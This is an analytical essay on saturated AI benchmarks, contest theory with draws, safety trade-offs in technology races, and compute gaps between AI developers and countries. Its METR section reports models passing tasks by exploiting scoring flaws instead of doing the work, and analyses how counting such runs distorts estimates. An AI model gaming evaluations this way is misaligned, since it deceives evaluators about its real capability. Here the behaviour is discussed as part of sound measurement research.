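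The choice of harness matters more than any of this. ARC Prize also ran Astra with its Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. These are the results at each level of effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
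| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the test is far from full, and more reasoning makes a large difference from Low upwards. The Provider Adapter nearly fills the test, and all six settings score within about 3 points of each other. Anyone who saw only the Provider Adapter scores might conclude that extra reasoning had stopped helping. Draws in chess encourage the same mistake.

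Before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the Standard harness understated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's answer that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, since customers use the whole system and researchers often want to compare the models. Comparing scores from different harnesses is harder to defend. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra's 99.9 percent next to 30.2 percent for Opus 5, and only a footnote mentions that Astra had a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. So the 32-point difference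 is real under one set of conditions, but could nearly disappear if each model had the best software available.

ARC-AGI-3 itself didn't stay empty for long. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100 percent for GPT-6.2, 99.1 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7 for Claude Fable 5.2. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had exactly the same score, 98.5 percent, and none had a higher one. Such an exact tie suggests that the last few tasks are faulty, or at least hard for some reason that more ability doesn't fix. On the later tests the same ten entries are not all alike:

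| Entry | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5% | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The list doesn't name the harness behind each figure, so some of the spread in the last column may come from differences in software. Weaker models were bunched at the bottom of ARC-AGI-3. Grok 4.5 scored 0.3 percent and Muse Spark Open 0.4 percent, although both had scored between 87 and 89 percent on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3 could separate models in the middle of its range, but few models' scores stayed there for long.

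### From a full test to open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 filled up in September 2026. OpenAI reports scores on the corrected version of 97.6 percent for Astra, 83.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2 for Opus 5, and calls the tier saturated. These percentages match 40, 34 and 30 correct answers out of 41, so each problem is worth 2.4 points and Astra missed one. A future model can beat Astra's score by at most one problem, however much better it is.

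Epoch AI's next test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), has no answer key. It collects 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on Erdős's problems, chose the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting, and included only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved just three to five Erdős problems of this standard. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step.

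A badly translated conjecture could spoil this test, though a wrong answer key can't. Bloom reviewed the statements that Epoch translated automatically. The test has no known ceiling, because nobody knows how many of the conjectures can be proved with present methods.

By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures. Not all of these solutions count as benchmark results. Epoch AI separately lists those from its official runs, its own less systematic attempts and outsiders. Outside solutions include those from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs, which settled many conjectures at once. Later models may learn published proofs in training, so Epoch suggests comparing them only on conjectures that were still open when their training data ended. As more are solved, the remaining problems will be fewer and probably harder, and many models could end up tied at zero.

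### METR's 16-hour limit

Time horizons were supposed to avoid this difficulty, but they are still limited by the tasks used to measure them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks and then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It works much like an ability score in the Rasch model, with difficulty measured in human working hours. The horizon has no upper limit, but METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

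As a simplified example, suppose that each doubling of task length halves a model's odds of success, and that the longest tasks in the collection take eight hours. A model that solves eight out of ten of these longest tasks has odds of 4 to 1, so its horizon is 4 times 8, or 32 hours. If it solves one more, perhaps by luck, the odds rise to 9 to 1 and the estimated horizon more than doubles, to 72 hours. If it solves all ten, these tasks give no upper limit on its horizon.

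Cheating makes this worse. A model may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and METR must decide how to count such a run. If the model in the same example solves six tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails one, its horizon is 12 hours when cheating counts as failure and 72 hours when it counts as success. METR has reported an even wider range for a real model, from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how cheating was scored. A rival with a horizon of 30 hours without cheating could be far ahead of that model or far behind it.

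A ceiling on accuracy makes a model near 100 percent look almost equal to its rivals, but this limit can make small differences look enormous. When a model's horizon is beyond the longest tasks, the estimate is too noisy to show whether the differences are small or large.

### Counting errors and combining tests

Harder tests are the most direct remedy, but they are expensive to write and, as ARC-AGI-3 showed, may last only months. A cheaper approach is to compare errors instead of correct answers. On the easy tasks in the Rasch example, the weaker model makes 2.7 times as many errors as the stronger one, almost exactly the true ratio of their odds. On the medium tasks, it makes only 1.9 times as many. Error ratios are therefore most useful on easy tasks, where the models' accuracy scores are too close together to show the difference well.

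Error ratios can also change sharply when one model makes very few errors. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Opus 5 missed 11 problems and Astra missed one, but a second miss by Astra would have cut the ratio from 11 to 5.5. According to The Next Web, OpenAI changed its published score for Claude Fable 5.1 on this test from 87.8 percent to 78 after launch, and then settled on 83. Those scores correspond to 5, 9 and 7 errors, so the model's error ratio to Astra went from 5 to 9 to 7. GPT-6.2 had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, so its result there can't be compared with any other model's by error ratio.

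Faulty tasks distort measured differences even more. In the earlier example, two models solve 98 and 99 percent of the sound tasks, so the weaker one makes twice as many real mistakes. If 16 percent of all tasks are impossible, its recorded errors are only 5 percent higher. Counting the tasks that only one model solves avoids this problem because it excludes the impossible tasks, which both models fail. The ratio between the two models' counts is still about 2 to 1. This method is the best simple measure for a nearly full test, provided that neither model has memorised answers, but it requires results for each task, and most announcements give only the total score.

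Evaluators can also measure something that has not reached its limit. ARC Prize found that Astra, using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, took 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Two models that finish every game can still differ in actions, time or cost, though a customer who only wants the job done may not care.

Epoch joins many tests together in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number for ability. Each benchmark gets two numbers, one for its difficulty and one for how steeply scores rise with ability. Epoch chooses the values that best reproduce the published scores. This extends the Rasch idea from single tasks to whole benchmarks and adds the steepness number.

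Placing models and benchmarks on a common Rasch scale makes it possible to compare models that haven't taken the same test. Suppose an older model scores 88 percent on an easy benchmark and 27 percent on a hard one. If both benchmarks have the ordinary Rasch steepness, the model's ability is two logits above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and one logit below that of the hard one, so the hard benchmark is three logits harder. A newer model that scores 73 percent on the hard benchmark is one logit above it, and therefore four logits above the easy one. It could be expected to score 98 percent on the easy benchmark, so it doesn't need to take it. As one benchmark fills up, a harder one can replace it, just as Elo ratings connect players who have never met.

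An index like this still depends on having some benchmark that the leaders haven't filled. It can also understate a model's ability when a test is faulty. If the real ceiling is 84 percent and the fitted curve runs to 100, a model that solves every sound task will seem to have room for improvement. A single score also can't show that two models have different strengths. In OpenAI's own table, Astra leads Opus 5 by 24 points on FrontierMath Tier 4 but trails it by 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in many subjects. On the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, another combined measure, Astra scores 61.2 and Opus 5 scores 63.1, which puts them close together and in the opposite order from ARC-AGI-3.

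### Were the new tests picked to show a gap?

A sceptic could object that a gap on a new test proves little, because people introduce new tests when the old ones stop separating models. With enough tests to choose from, some will show a gap by luck. If two equally able models took twenty tests, each with 100 tasks of medium difficulty, the largest gap would typically be about 15 points.

Choosing tasks because a particular model failed them biases the comparison against that model. If two equal models each solve half of a set at random, and someone keeps only the tasks that the first model failed, the first model scores zero on the new set and the second scores about 50 percent. Part of this gap would vanish if the first model tried the tasks again.

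Companies can also influence their scores after a test exists. The Next Web quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use the word "benchmaxxing" for repeating evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores often shift in the final hours before a launch, and proposed that companies state what changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI estimates the noise in most evaluations at a few percentage points, which is more than the difference between Astra and Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-1.

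The objection is weaker when the tasks were fixed before the models were scored. ARC Prize set the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 by testing about 500 members of the public before the launch, and then scored Opus 5 and Astra on the finished test. It wanted games that AI systems found hard, but it couldn't have picked them to favour one of these two models. Chess organisers can offset a lopsided opening by having the players repeat it with colours reversed. Benchmarks can't do this, and fixing the tasks in advance is probably the nearest substitute.

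Unfilled tests don't always show a gap either. On the coding test DeepSWE, OpenAI reports 74.1 percent for Astra, 73.8 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 73.7 for Opus 5. On another coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra has 57.9 percent and Opus 5 has 52.6, but Gemini 3.8 Flash has only 19.1. A score of 74 percent normally leaves plenty of room to separate models. The three models may be equally good at the kind of work in DeepSWE, or faulty tasks may have lowered the test's real ceiling to not far above their scores. An audit like the ones on SWE-bench could distinguish between these explanations.

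## Does the chance of a draw make rivals spend less?

If nobody gets the prize after a draw, the chance of a draw gives rivals less to fight for, and in several published models they spend less. In others they spend as much as they would without draws, or slightly more, because extra effort can turn a draw into a win.

The simplest case without draws has two equally able rivals, a prize worth 1, and Tullock's formula with an exponent of 1, so each side's chance of winning is its share of total spending. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing only its own spending, each spends 0.25. If one side spent 1 percent more, or an extra 0.0025, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 50.25 percent, which is also worth 0.0025.

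The same reasoning gives a rule for any contest in which a draw pays nothing:

each side's spending = its chance of winning × its response

Each side's spending, as a share of the prize, equals its chance of winning multiplied by its response, which is the percentage by which that chance rises when the side spends 1 percent more. Without draws, the chance and the response are both 0.5, so each side spends 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If an organiser cancelled half of the contests at random and kept the prizes for those contests, the chance of winning would fall to 0.25, the response would stay at 0.5, and each side would spend 0.125. Draws also lower the chance of winning, but they can change the response too.

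### When nobody succeeds

In a model of innovation that Glenn Loury published in 1979, several firms spend money on research and all of them may fail. Blavatskyy (2010), in *Contest success function with the possibility of a draw*, later derived this type of formula from a list of basic requirements, as Skaperdas had done for contests without draws. In the simple version that Franke and Metzger (2023), in *Repeated Contests with Draws*, use, a side that spends x against a rival's y has this chance of winning:

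x / (x + y + r)

The remaining probability, r / (x + y + r), is the chance of a draw. In the lottery, r is the number of tickets that belong to nobody, and the prize stays unclaimed if one of them comes up. As the rivals spend more, those tickets become a smaller share of the total, so draws become less likely.

With r = 0.375, half of the contests between equal rivals end in draws and each side spends 0.1875. That is less than the 0.25 each would spend without draws, but more than the 0.125 under random cancellation, because extra effort also makes a draw less likely. Deng, Wang and Wu (2018), in *Incentives in lottery contests with draws*, found that allowing draws in a contest of this kind always reduces total spending. The winner's expected spending can still rise if the two sides value the prize very differently.

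Spending also depends on what happens after a draw. Franke and Metzger studied rivals who replay a drawn contest. If the rivals decide what to spend one round at a time, they spend more in total than in a contest without draws. With r = 0.375 and no limit on replays, each side spends 0.156 a round, but a contest lasts 2.2 rounds on average, so each side's expected total is 0.344. If the rivals must commit their spending for every round in advance, and the last round always has a winner, the total is the same as without draws.

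### When nobody wins by enough

In another group of models, a close result counts as a draw. *Contests with draws* (Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak, 2019) traces the idea back at least to Barry Nalebuff and Joseph Stiglitz, who found in 1983 that the possibility of a draw can increase effort. The threshold model discussed earlier for chess engines and language models belongs to this group.

Jia (2012), in *Contests with the Probability of a Draw*, derived the chances of winning under such a threshold. If one side must outperform the other by a ratio κ to win, the formula is the one Rao and Kupper used for ties, with spending in place of strength. For two equal rivals, with an exponent of 1 and no reward for a draw, each side spends κ/(1+κ)². At κ = 2, they draw a third of their contests and spend 0.222 each. At κ = 3, they draw half and spend 0.1875 each, the same as in the example with unclaimed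 tickets.

Jia also found that these models can have more than one equilibrium, which happens in this example when κ is above 3. At κ = 4, it is an equilibrium for both sides to spend 0.16, and also for one to spend 0.233 and the other 0.034. In the second case, the side that spends more wins 63 percent of the contests and loses about 4 percent. The two sides are equally able, so a large gap in spending or results doesn't prove a gap in ability. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* proves that there is only one equilibrium if a coin toss decides who gets the prize after a draw, so the unequal outcomes then disappear.

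Thresholds have a less predictable effect in an all-pay auction, where luck plays no part. Gelder, Kovenock and Roberson (2016), in *All-Pay Auctions with Ties*, assume that a side must outbid its rival by more than a fixed amount to win, and that if neither does, each receives the same fraction of the prize. A side can try to win outright or spend less and aim for a tie, and in equilibrium it usually chooses at random. Expected bids can rise or fall as the required margin widens or as a tie becomes more valuable.

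### When draws peak between equals

Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak start from a contest without draws, in which s is one side's share of the total effort, and raise that share to a power:

chance of winning = s^k

When k = 1, there are no draws. When k = 2, the formula describes two candidates who compete on two tasks and must win both to be promoted. If each wins one task, neither is promoted. For any k above 1, a draw is most likely when both sides make the same effort, and doubling both efforts doesn't change the chance of a win or a draw.

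The equilibrium for two equal rivals and a prize of 1 takes three steps:

1. If both sides spend x and one adds a tiny amount e, its share rises by e/(4x).
2. When the share is one half, each extra unit of share adds k/2^(k−1) to the chance of winning.
3. The extra chance is therefore e × k/(2^(k+1) × x). It equals the extra cost, e, when x = k/2^(k+1).

| k | Contests drawn | Each side's chance of winning | Response | Each side's spending |
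|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.75 | 0.265 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 75% | 12.5% | 1.5 | 0.1875 |

So draws need not reduce spending. Between k = 1 and k = 2 they increase it slightly, and spending peaks at about k = 1.44. Each side wins less often, but its chance of winning depends more on its own effort. In the promotion contest, a candidate who works a little harder improves the odds on both tasks.

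The rivals don't benefit from this. If a draw pays nothing, each side's expected profit falls from 0.25 at k = 1 to 0.09 at k = 1.5 and zero at k = 2. The organiser does better, because at k = 2 the two sides still spend 0.5 between them but the organiser pays the prize only half the time. At k = 3 a draw must be worth at least a twelfth of the prize, or the rivals would lose money on average and this equilibrium would not exist.

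The increase also occurs only with exactly two rivals. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak show that draws always reduce spending in their model when there are three or more. This limits how far the result applies to AI, where more than two companies compete at the frontier.

Football provides some evidence for the model. *An application of contest success functions for draws on European soccer* (Yildizparlak, 2018) tested three formulas on 10,569 matches from seven major leagues, using the market value of each line-up to measure talent. The two formulas in which draws depend mainly on the difference in talent fitted much better than the one in which they depend on total talent. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak add that estimated k was close to 1.44 in all the prominent leagues. At that value, two equal teams would draw 26 percent of their matches and make more effort than at any other value of k.

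### What a draw is worth

In the cases so far, rivals got nothing for a draw, but chess gives each player half a point and two companies with equally good products may share a market. In Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak's model, a reward for drawing has no effect on how much equal rivals spend, though one might expect it to make them relax.

In the contest with two tasks, equal rivals each win 25 percent of the time and draw 50 percent. If one side increases its share of the effort from 50 to 51 percent, it wins 26.01 percent of the time and loses 24.01 percent. The chance of a draw drops only to 49.98 percent. A draw is most likely when effort is equal, so a small change in effort hardly affects the chance of one, and the reward for a draw doesn't affect how much effort each side chooses. The same holds at equal spending in Jia's ratio model.

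This does not hold in the contest with unclaimed tickets, where less effort means more draws. With r = 0.375, splitting the prize equally after a draw cuts each side's spending from 0.1875 to 0.0625 and raises the share of draws from 50 to 75 percent. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, finds that sharing out an unclaimed prize has the same effect as giving each contestant a headstart, which helps explain the large fall in spending. Here each side starts with 0.1875 free tickets and buys only enough to bring its total to 0.25.

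The value of a draw also matters when one side has limited resources. Suppose the poorer of two rivals in the two-task contest can spend at most 0.1. The richer side spends 0.216 if a draw is worth half the prize and 0.237 if it is worth a third. The poorer side spends its full 0.1 in both cases. It would like to spend more to get closer to its rival but can't, while the richer side can make a draw more likely by spending less. A more valuable draw therefore reduces total spending.

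Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak suggest that this may explain why football leagues began in the 1980s to award three points for a win instead of two, while keeping one point for a draw. The change reduced the value of a draw from half a win to a third. Teams differ greatly in talent, so the model predicts more total effort under the new rule. In the example, though, total spending rises only from 0.316 to 0.337, and draws fall from 43 to 42 percent.

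Some contests have a default winner after a draw, as in boxing, where the champion usually keeps the title. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* shows that, across a broad range of models, both sides put in less effort when drawn prizes are more likely to go to the stronger side. In a contest with two tasks and an exponent of 0.5, where the stronger side values the prize at 2 and the weaker side at 1, their total effort is 0.30 if the stronger side gets every drawn prize, 0.36 if a coin toss decides, and 0.43 if the weaker side gets it. Giving draws to the weaker side rewards it for getting close and means the stronger side must win outright to get the prize.

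A customer who sees no difference between two language models and stays with the current supplier applies this kind of rule. If that supplier is also the stronger company, the result suggests that both companies would spend less than if such customers chose at random.

### When better play brings more draws

None of these models fits chess. The two copies of Komodo drew more often when both had more thinking time in the same ratio. Raising both sides' effort in the same ratio makes draws less likely in the contest with unclaimed tickets, and has no effect on them in Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak's model or Jia's ratio model. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak's review of the literature on draws includes no model in which draws rise with total effort.

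The following formula is an illustration of that pattern, not a published model. With s again as one side's share of the total spending, let

chance of winning = s / (1 + c(x + y))

The number c sets how quickly the chance of a draw rises as the two sides spend more. When c = 0, the formula is Tullock's. We assume for now that a draw pays nothing. Two equal rivals then each spend the amount x that satisfies 4x(1 + 2cx)² = 1.

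| c | Each side's spending | Contests drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | None |
| 1 | 0.149 | 23% |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.015 | 75% |

Spending falls faster here than under random cancellation, because a side that tries harder improves its share of the wins but also makes a draw more likely. The next table compares all of these contests, with each set to end in a draw half the time when a draw earns no reward. The last column changes only the reward for a draw.

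| Why contests end in draws | Response | Spending if a draw pays nothing | Spending if a draw pays half the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cancellation | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Nobody succeeds (r = 0.375) | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| The margin is too small (κ = 3) | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Each side wins one of two tasks (k = 2) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Better play brings more draws (c = 8) | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.098 |

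With the same share of draws, spending ranges from a quarter of its level without draws to the full amount, so the share of draws alone is not enough to predict how much two rivals will spend. A reward for drawing can also raise or lower spending. It raises spending in the bottom row because effort there produces draws, which are now rewarded.

The models also give different results when the prize grows. In the illustration with c = 1, a prize eight times as large raises each side's spending a little more than threefold, from 0.149 to 0.5, and draws rise from 23 to 50 percent. In the contest with unclaimed tickets and r = 0.375, the same change raises spending more than tenfold, from 0.1875 to 1.98, and draws fall from 50 to 9 percent. If frontier AI resembled chess, a bigger market would bring more draws, and spending would rise proportionally less than the prize. But the votes on language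 models discussed earlier do not establish such a pattern.

The illustration works only when the rivals are fairly close in spending. At c = 1, if one side spends 0.15 and the other spends more than about 0.42, spending more would lower the bigger spender's chance of winning, because it would add more draws than wins. In chess, by contrast, a much stronger player wins more often by getting even stronger. A realistic model would have to let draws depend on how well the weaker side defends.

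### Cutting corners to win

A rival with a fixed budget can still try harder by taking less care. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states that compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as an advanced AI system or a biological weapon. Each state has a fixed research capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level.

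A state's chance of winning depends on the difference in performance multiplied by m, which measures decisiveness, like the exponent in Tullock's formula. The winner then uses the technology, and its chance of avoiding a disaster equals its safety level. A disaster leaves both states with nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much a state minds losing to its rival.

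When the states are equally capable and both know it, the solution is short:

safety = 2 / (m × η), or 1 if that is smaller

With η = 0.9, both states choose full safety when m is below about 2.2. The chance of disaster is 56 percent at m = 5 and 78 percent at m = 10. In a more decisive race, giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk, unless it is zero, rises with decisiveness if neither state knows either side's capability or if each knows only its own. When both capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher at extremely high decisiveness than at almost none. In their simulations of that case, risk rises sharply with decisiveness (m), then falls slightly once m passes about 20.

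Knowing a rival's capability can make the race safer or more dangerous. A state that learns it is far behind has little reason to take risks, so the leader can be careful. But if two states learn they are nearly level, both will take risks. In the limit where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, a lead of 0.09 gives a 90 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.9 gives none.

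Which effect is stronger depends on m. In a simulation with η = 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. A race is never riskier when neither state knows even its own capability than when each knows only its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted about its missile production but kept its real numbers secret. The United States believed it was far behind and hurried to build its own missiles, yet by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model but doesn't test it, because nobody measured how decisive the race was. The model also assumes that both states know the value of m, which is unlikely for a new technology.

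The model has no draws, since the two chances of winning always add up to 1, so it can't show directly how a draw would affect safety. The effect would depend on what a draw means. If neither state finishes the technology, nobody deploys it and the disaster in the model can't happen, but if both finish it, both can cause a disaster. An extension of the model comes closer to the second case by letting the loser's choices affect the risk too. Each state then invests less in safety, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. A draw might also deter both states from using what they have built, but the model leaves out this possibility.

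Draws also can't simply be treated as a lower m. In the contest with two tasks, half of the races between equal rivals end in draws, but each side's chance of winning responds twice as strongly to its own effort as in a contest without draws. Rivals could therefore still have good reason to cut corners.

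## Has the AI frontier become closer while computing gaps stayed large?

Contest formulas take each side's spending as known, but outsiders have to estimate what AI companies spend, and the tests that measure the results change every few months. The estimates still allow a rough answer. In June 2026, the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the two companies also had broadly similar amounts of compute. The computing gap between the United States and China is much larger, and the gap between their models on the index had not closed over the previous ten months and may have grown.

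### Who has the compute

Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The table combines the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with each developer's highest listed score on the index by June 2026.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 | 90% range | Best model on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 |
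| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 155.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Claude Fable 5, 161.0 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Muse Spark, 154.6 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Grok 4.3 Beta, 148.9 |

Only OpenAI has published its computing capacity over time, which it gave as electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from power, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales. For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is estimating how many chips go to the AI lab rather than to other products or cloud customers. The estimated ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had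 more capacity. OpenAI's central estimate is 1.5 times Anthropic's and 2.8 times SpaceXAI's.

These totals are a poor guide to how much compute was used to train any one model. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. In 2024, it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI's score table gives no training compute figures for any of the five models above.

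The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million. On these figures, about two thirds of it is outside the leading labs.

The gap between countries is wider. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate for those is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total of about 2 million, which is not much more than OpenAI used by itself.

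Chinese companies may also rent computers abroad, which American rules generally allow. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out these rentals. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the figures for China that they take from Epoch as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

The newest evidence, from November 2026, concerns single sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

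The shares of 72 and 10 percent cover all deliveries since 2022, so they don't show whether the gap between the countries has grown. Other figures suggest that compute has become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five American cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while Stanford HAI puts the growth in world capacity at 3.3-fold a year. Epoch also expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips.

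### Narrower on Arena, wider on the index

The claim that the frontier has converged rests mainly on Arena's votes. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic (1,503 points), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481) were close together, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*. Under the Elo formula, Anthropic's model has an expected score of 53 percent against OpenAI's. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7 percent.

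The Next Web (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points on Arena and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 percent of 1,464, but that percentage means very little because only differences matter on an Elo scale and its zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would shrink to 1.6 percent and every prediction would stay the same. The Next Web also compares the 2.7 percent with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on benchmarks in 2023, which are in a different unit.

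The Arena points do show a large change. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A 300-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 85 percent, while a 39-point lead corresponds to 56 percent. Part of the early gap existed because the Chinese competitors were so new. The first Chinese model in Epoch's US-China comparison, Baichuan1-7B, was about a ninth the size of its American counterpart.

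Other comparisons have moved in different directions. Several of them concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, while the American leaders are closed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, compared the two kinds on hacking tasks in July 2026 in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

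| Comparison | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, best American over best Chinese | Over 300 points (May 2023) | 39 points (March 2026) |
| Arena, best closed over best open | 0.5% (August 2024) | 3.3% (March 2026) |
| Epoch index, best American over best Chinese | 5.1 points (August 2025) | 8.1 points (June 2026) |
| Epoch index, lag of open models | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
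| AISI cyber tests, lag of open models | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) |

Two of the five gaps narrowed and three widened. The third row uses scores from a single edition of Epoch's index. It compares GPT-5 with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at the start, and GPT-5.5 Pro with Qwen3.7-Max at the end. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the rise from 5 to 8 only suggests that the gap widened. The choice of dates doesn't seem to explain the rise, because OpenAI had just moved ahead with GPT-5 in August 2025.

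Arena is also the measure most likely to make models look evenly matched, because it counts ties as half wins and many of its users ask easy questions.

### Seventeen new leaders in 28 months

GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Epoch counts 17 leading models from then to June 2026, which held first place for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 lasted longest, at 98 days.

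Many new leaders scored only slightly higher than the models they replaced. The best score rose by about 35 points over the whole period, an average of about 2 points per new leader, and the confidence range around a single score is wider than 2 points. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, so GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 with a score of 150.5 against 150.0. Epoch says several stays at the top would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

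The count also includes cases where a company's new model replaces its own earlier one at the top. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, and its o3-pro was replaced by GPT-5 and then GPT-5 Pro. According to the scores and release dates in Epoch's table, OpenAI held first place from June 10, 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. The short stays at the top that year were therefore mostly due to OpenAI's frequent releases. Its lead was often small, but counting leading models doesn't show how close the race was, because frequent releases by one company also raise the count.

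Arena and Epoch's index also differ on China. Stanford HAI writes that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, but no Chinese model has ever led on Epoch's index.

### The same lag, a different gap

A lag is the time a follower needs to match what the leader could do earlier. The gap in ability equals the lag multiplied by the speed at which the leader improves. If the leader's ability grows by 1.5 logits a year, a four-month lag is a gap of half a logit. If growth doubles to 3 logits a year, the gap doubles to one logit, even though the lag is still four months.

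The score gap depends on the test as well. These examples use the Rasch model, with a four-month lag in every row:

| | Gap in ability | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, medium test | 0.5 logits | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| Fast progress, same test nearly full | 1 logit | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| Fast progress, new hard test | 1 logit | 50% | 27% | 23 points |

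From the first row to the second, the lag stays the same, the ability gap doubles, and the score gap falls by three quarters.

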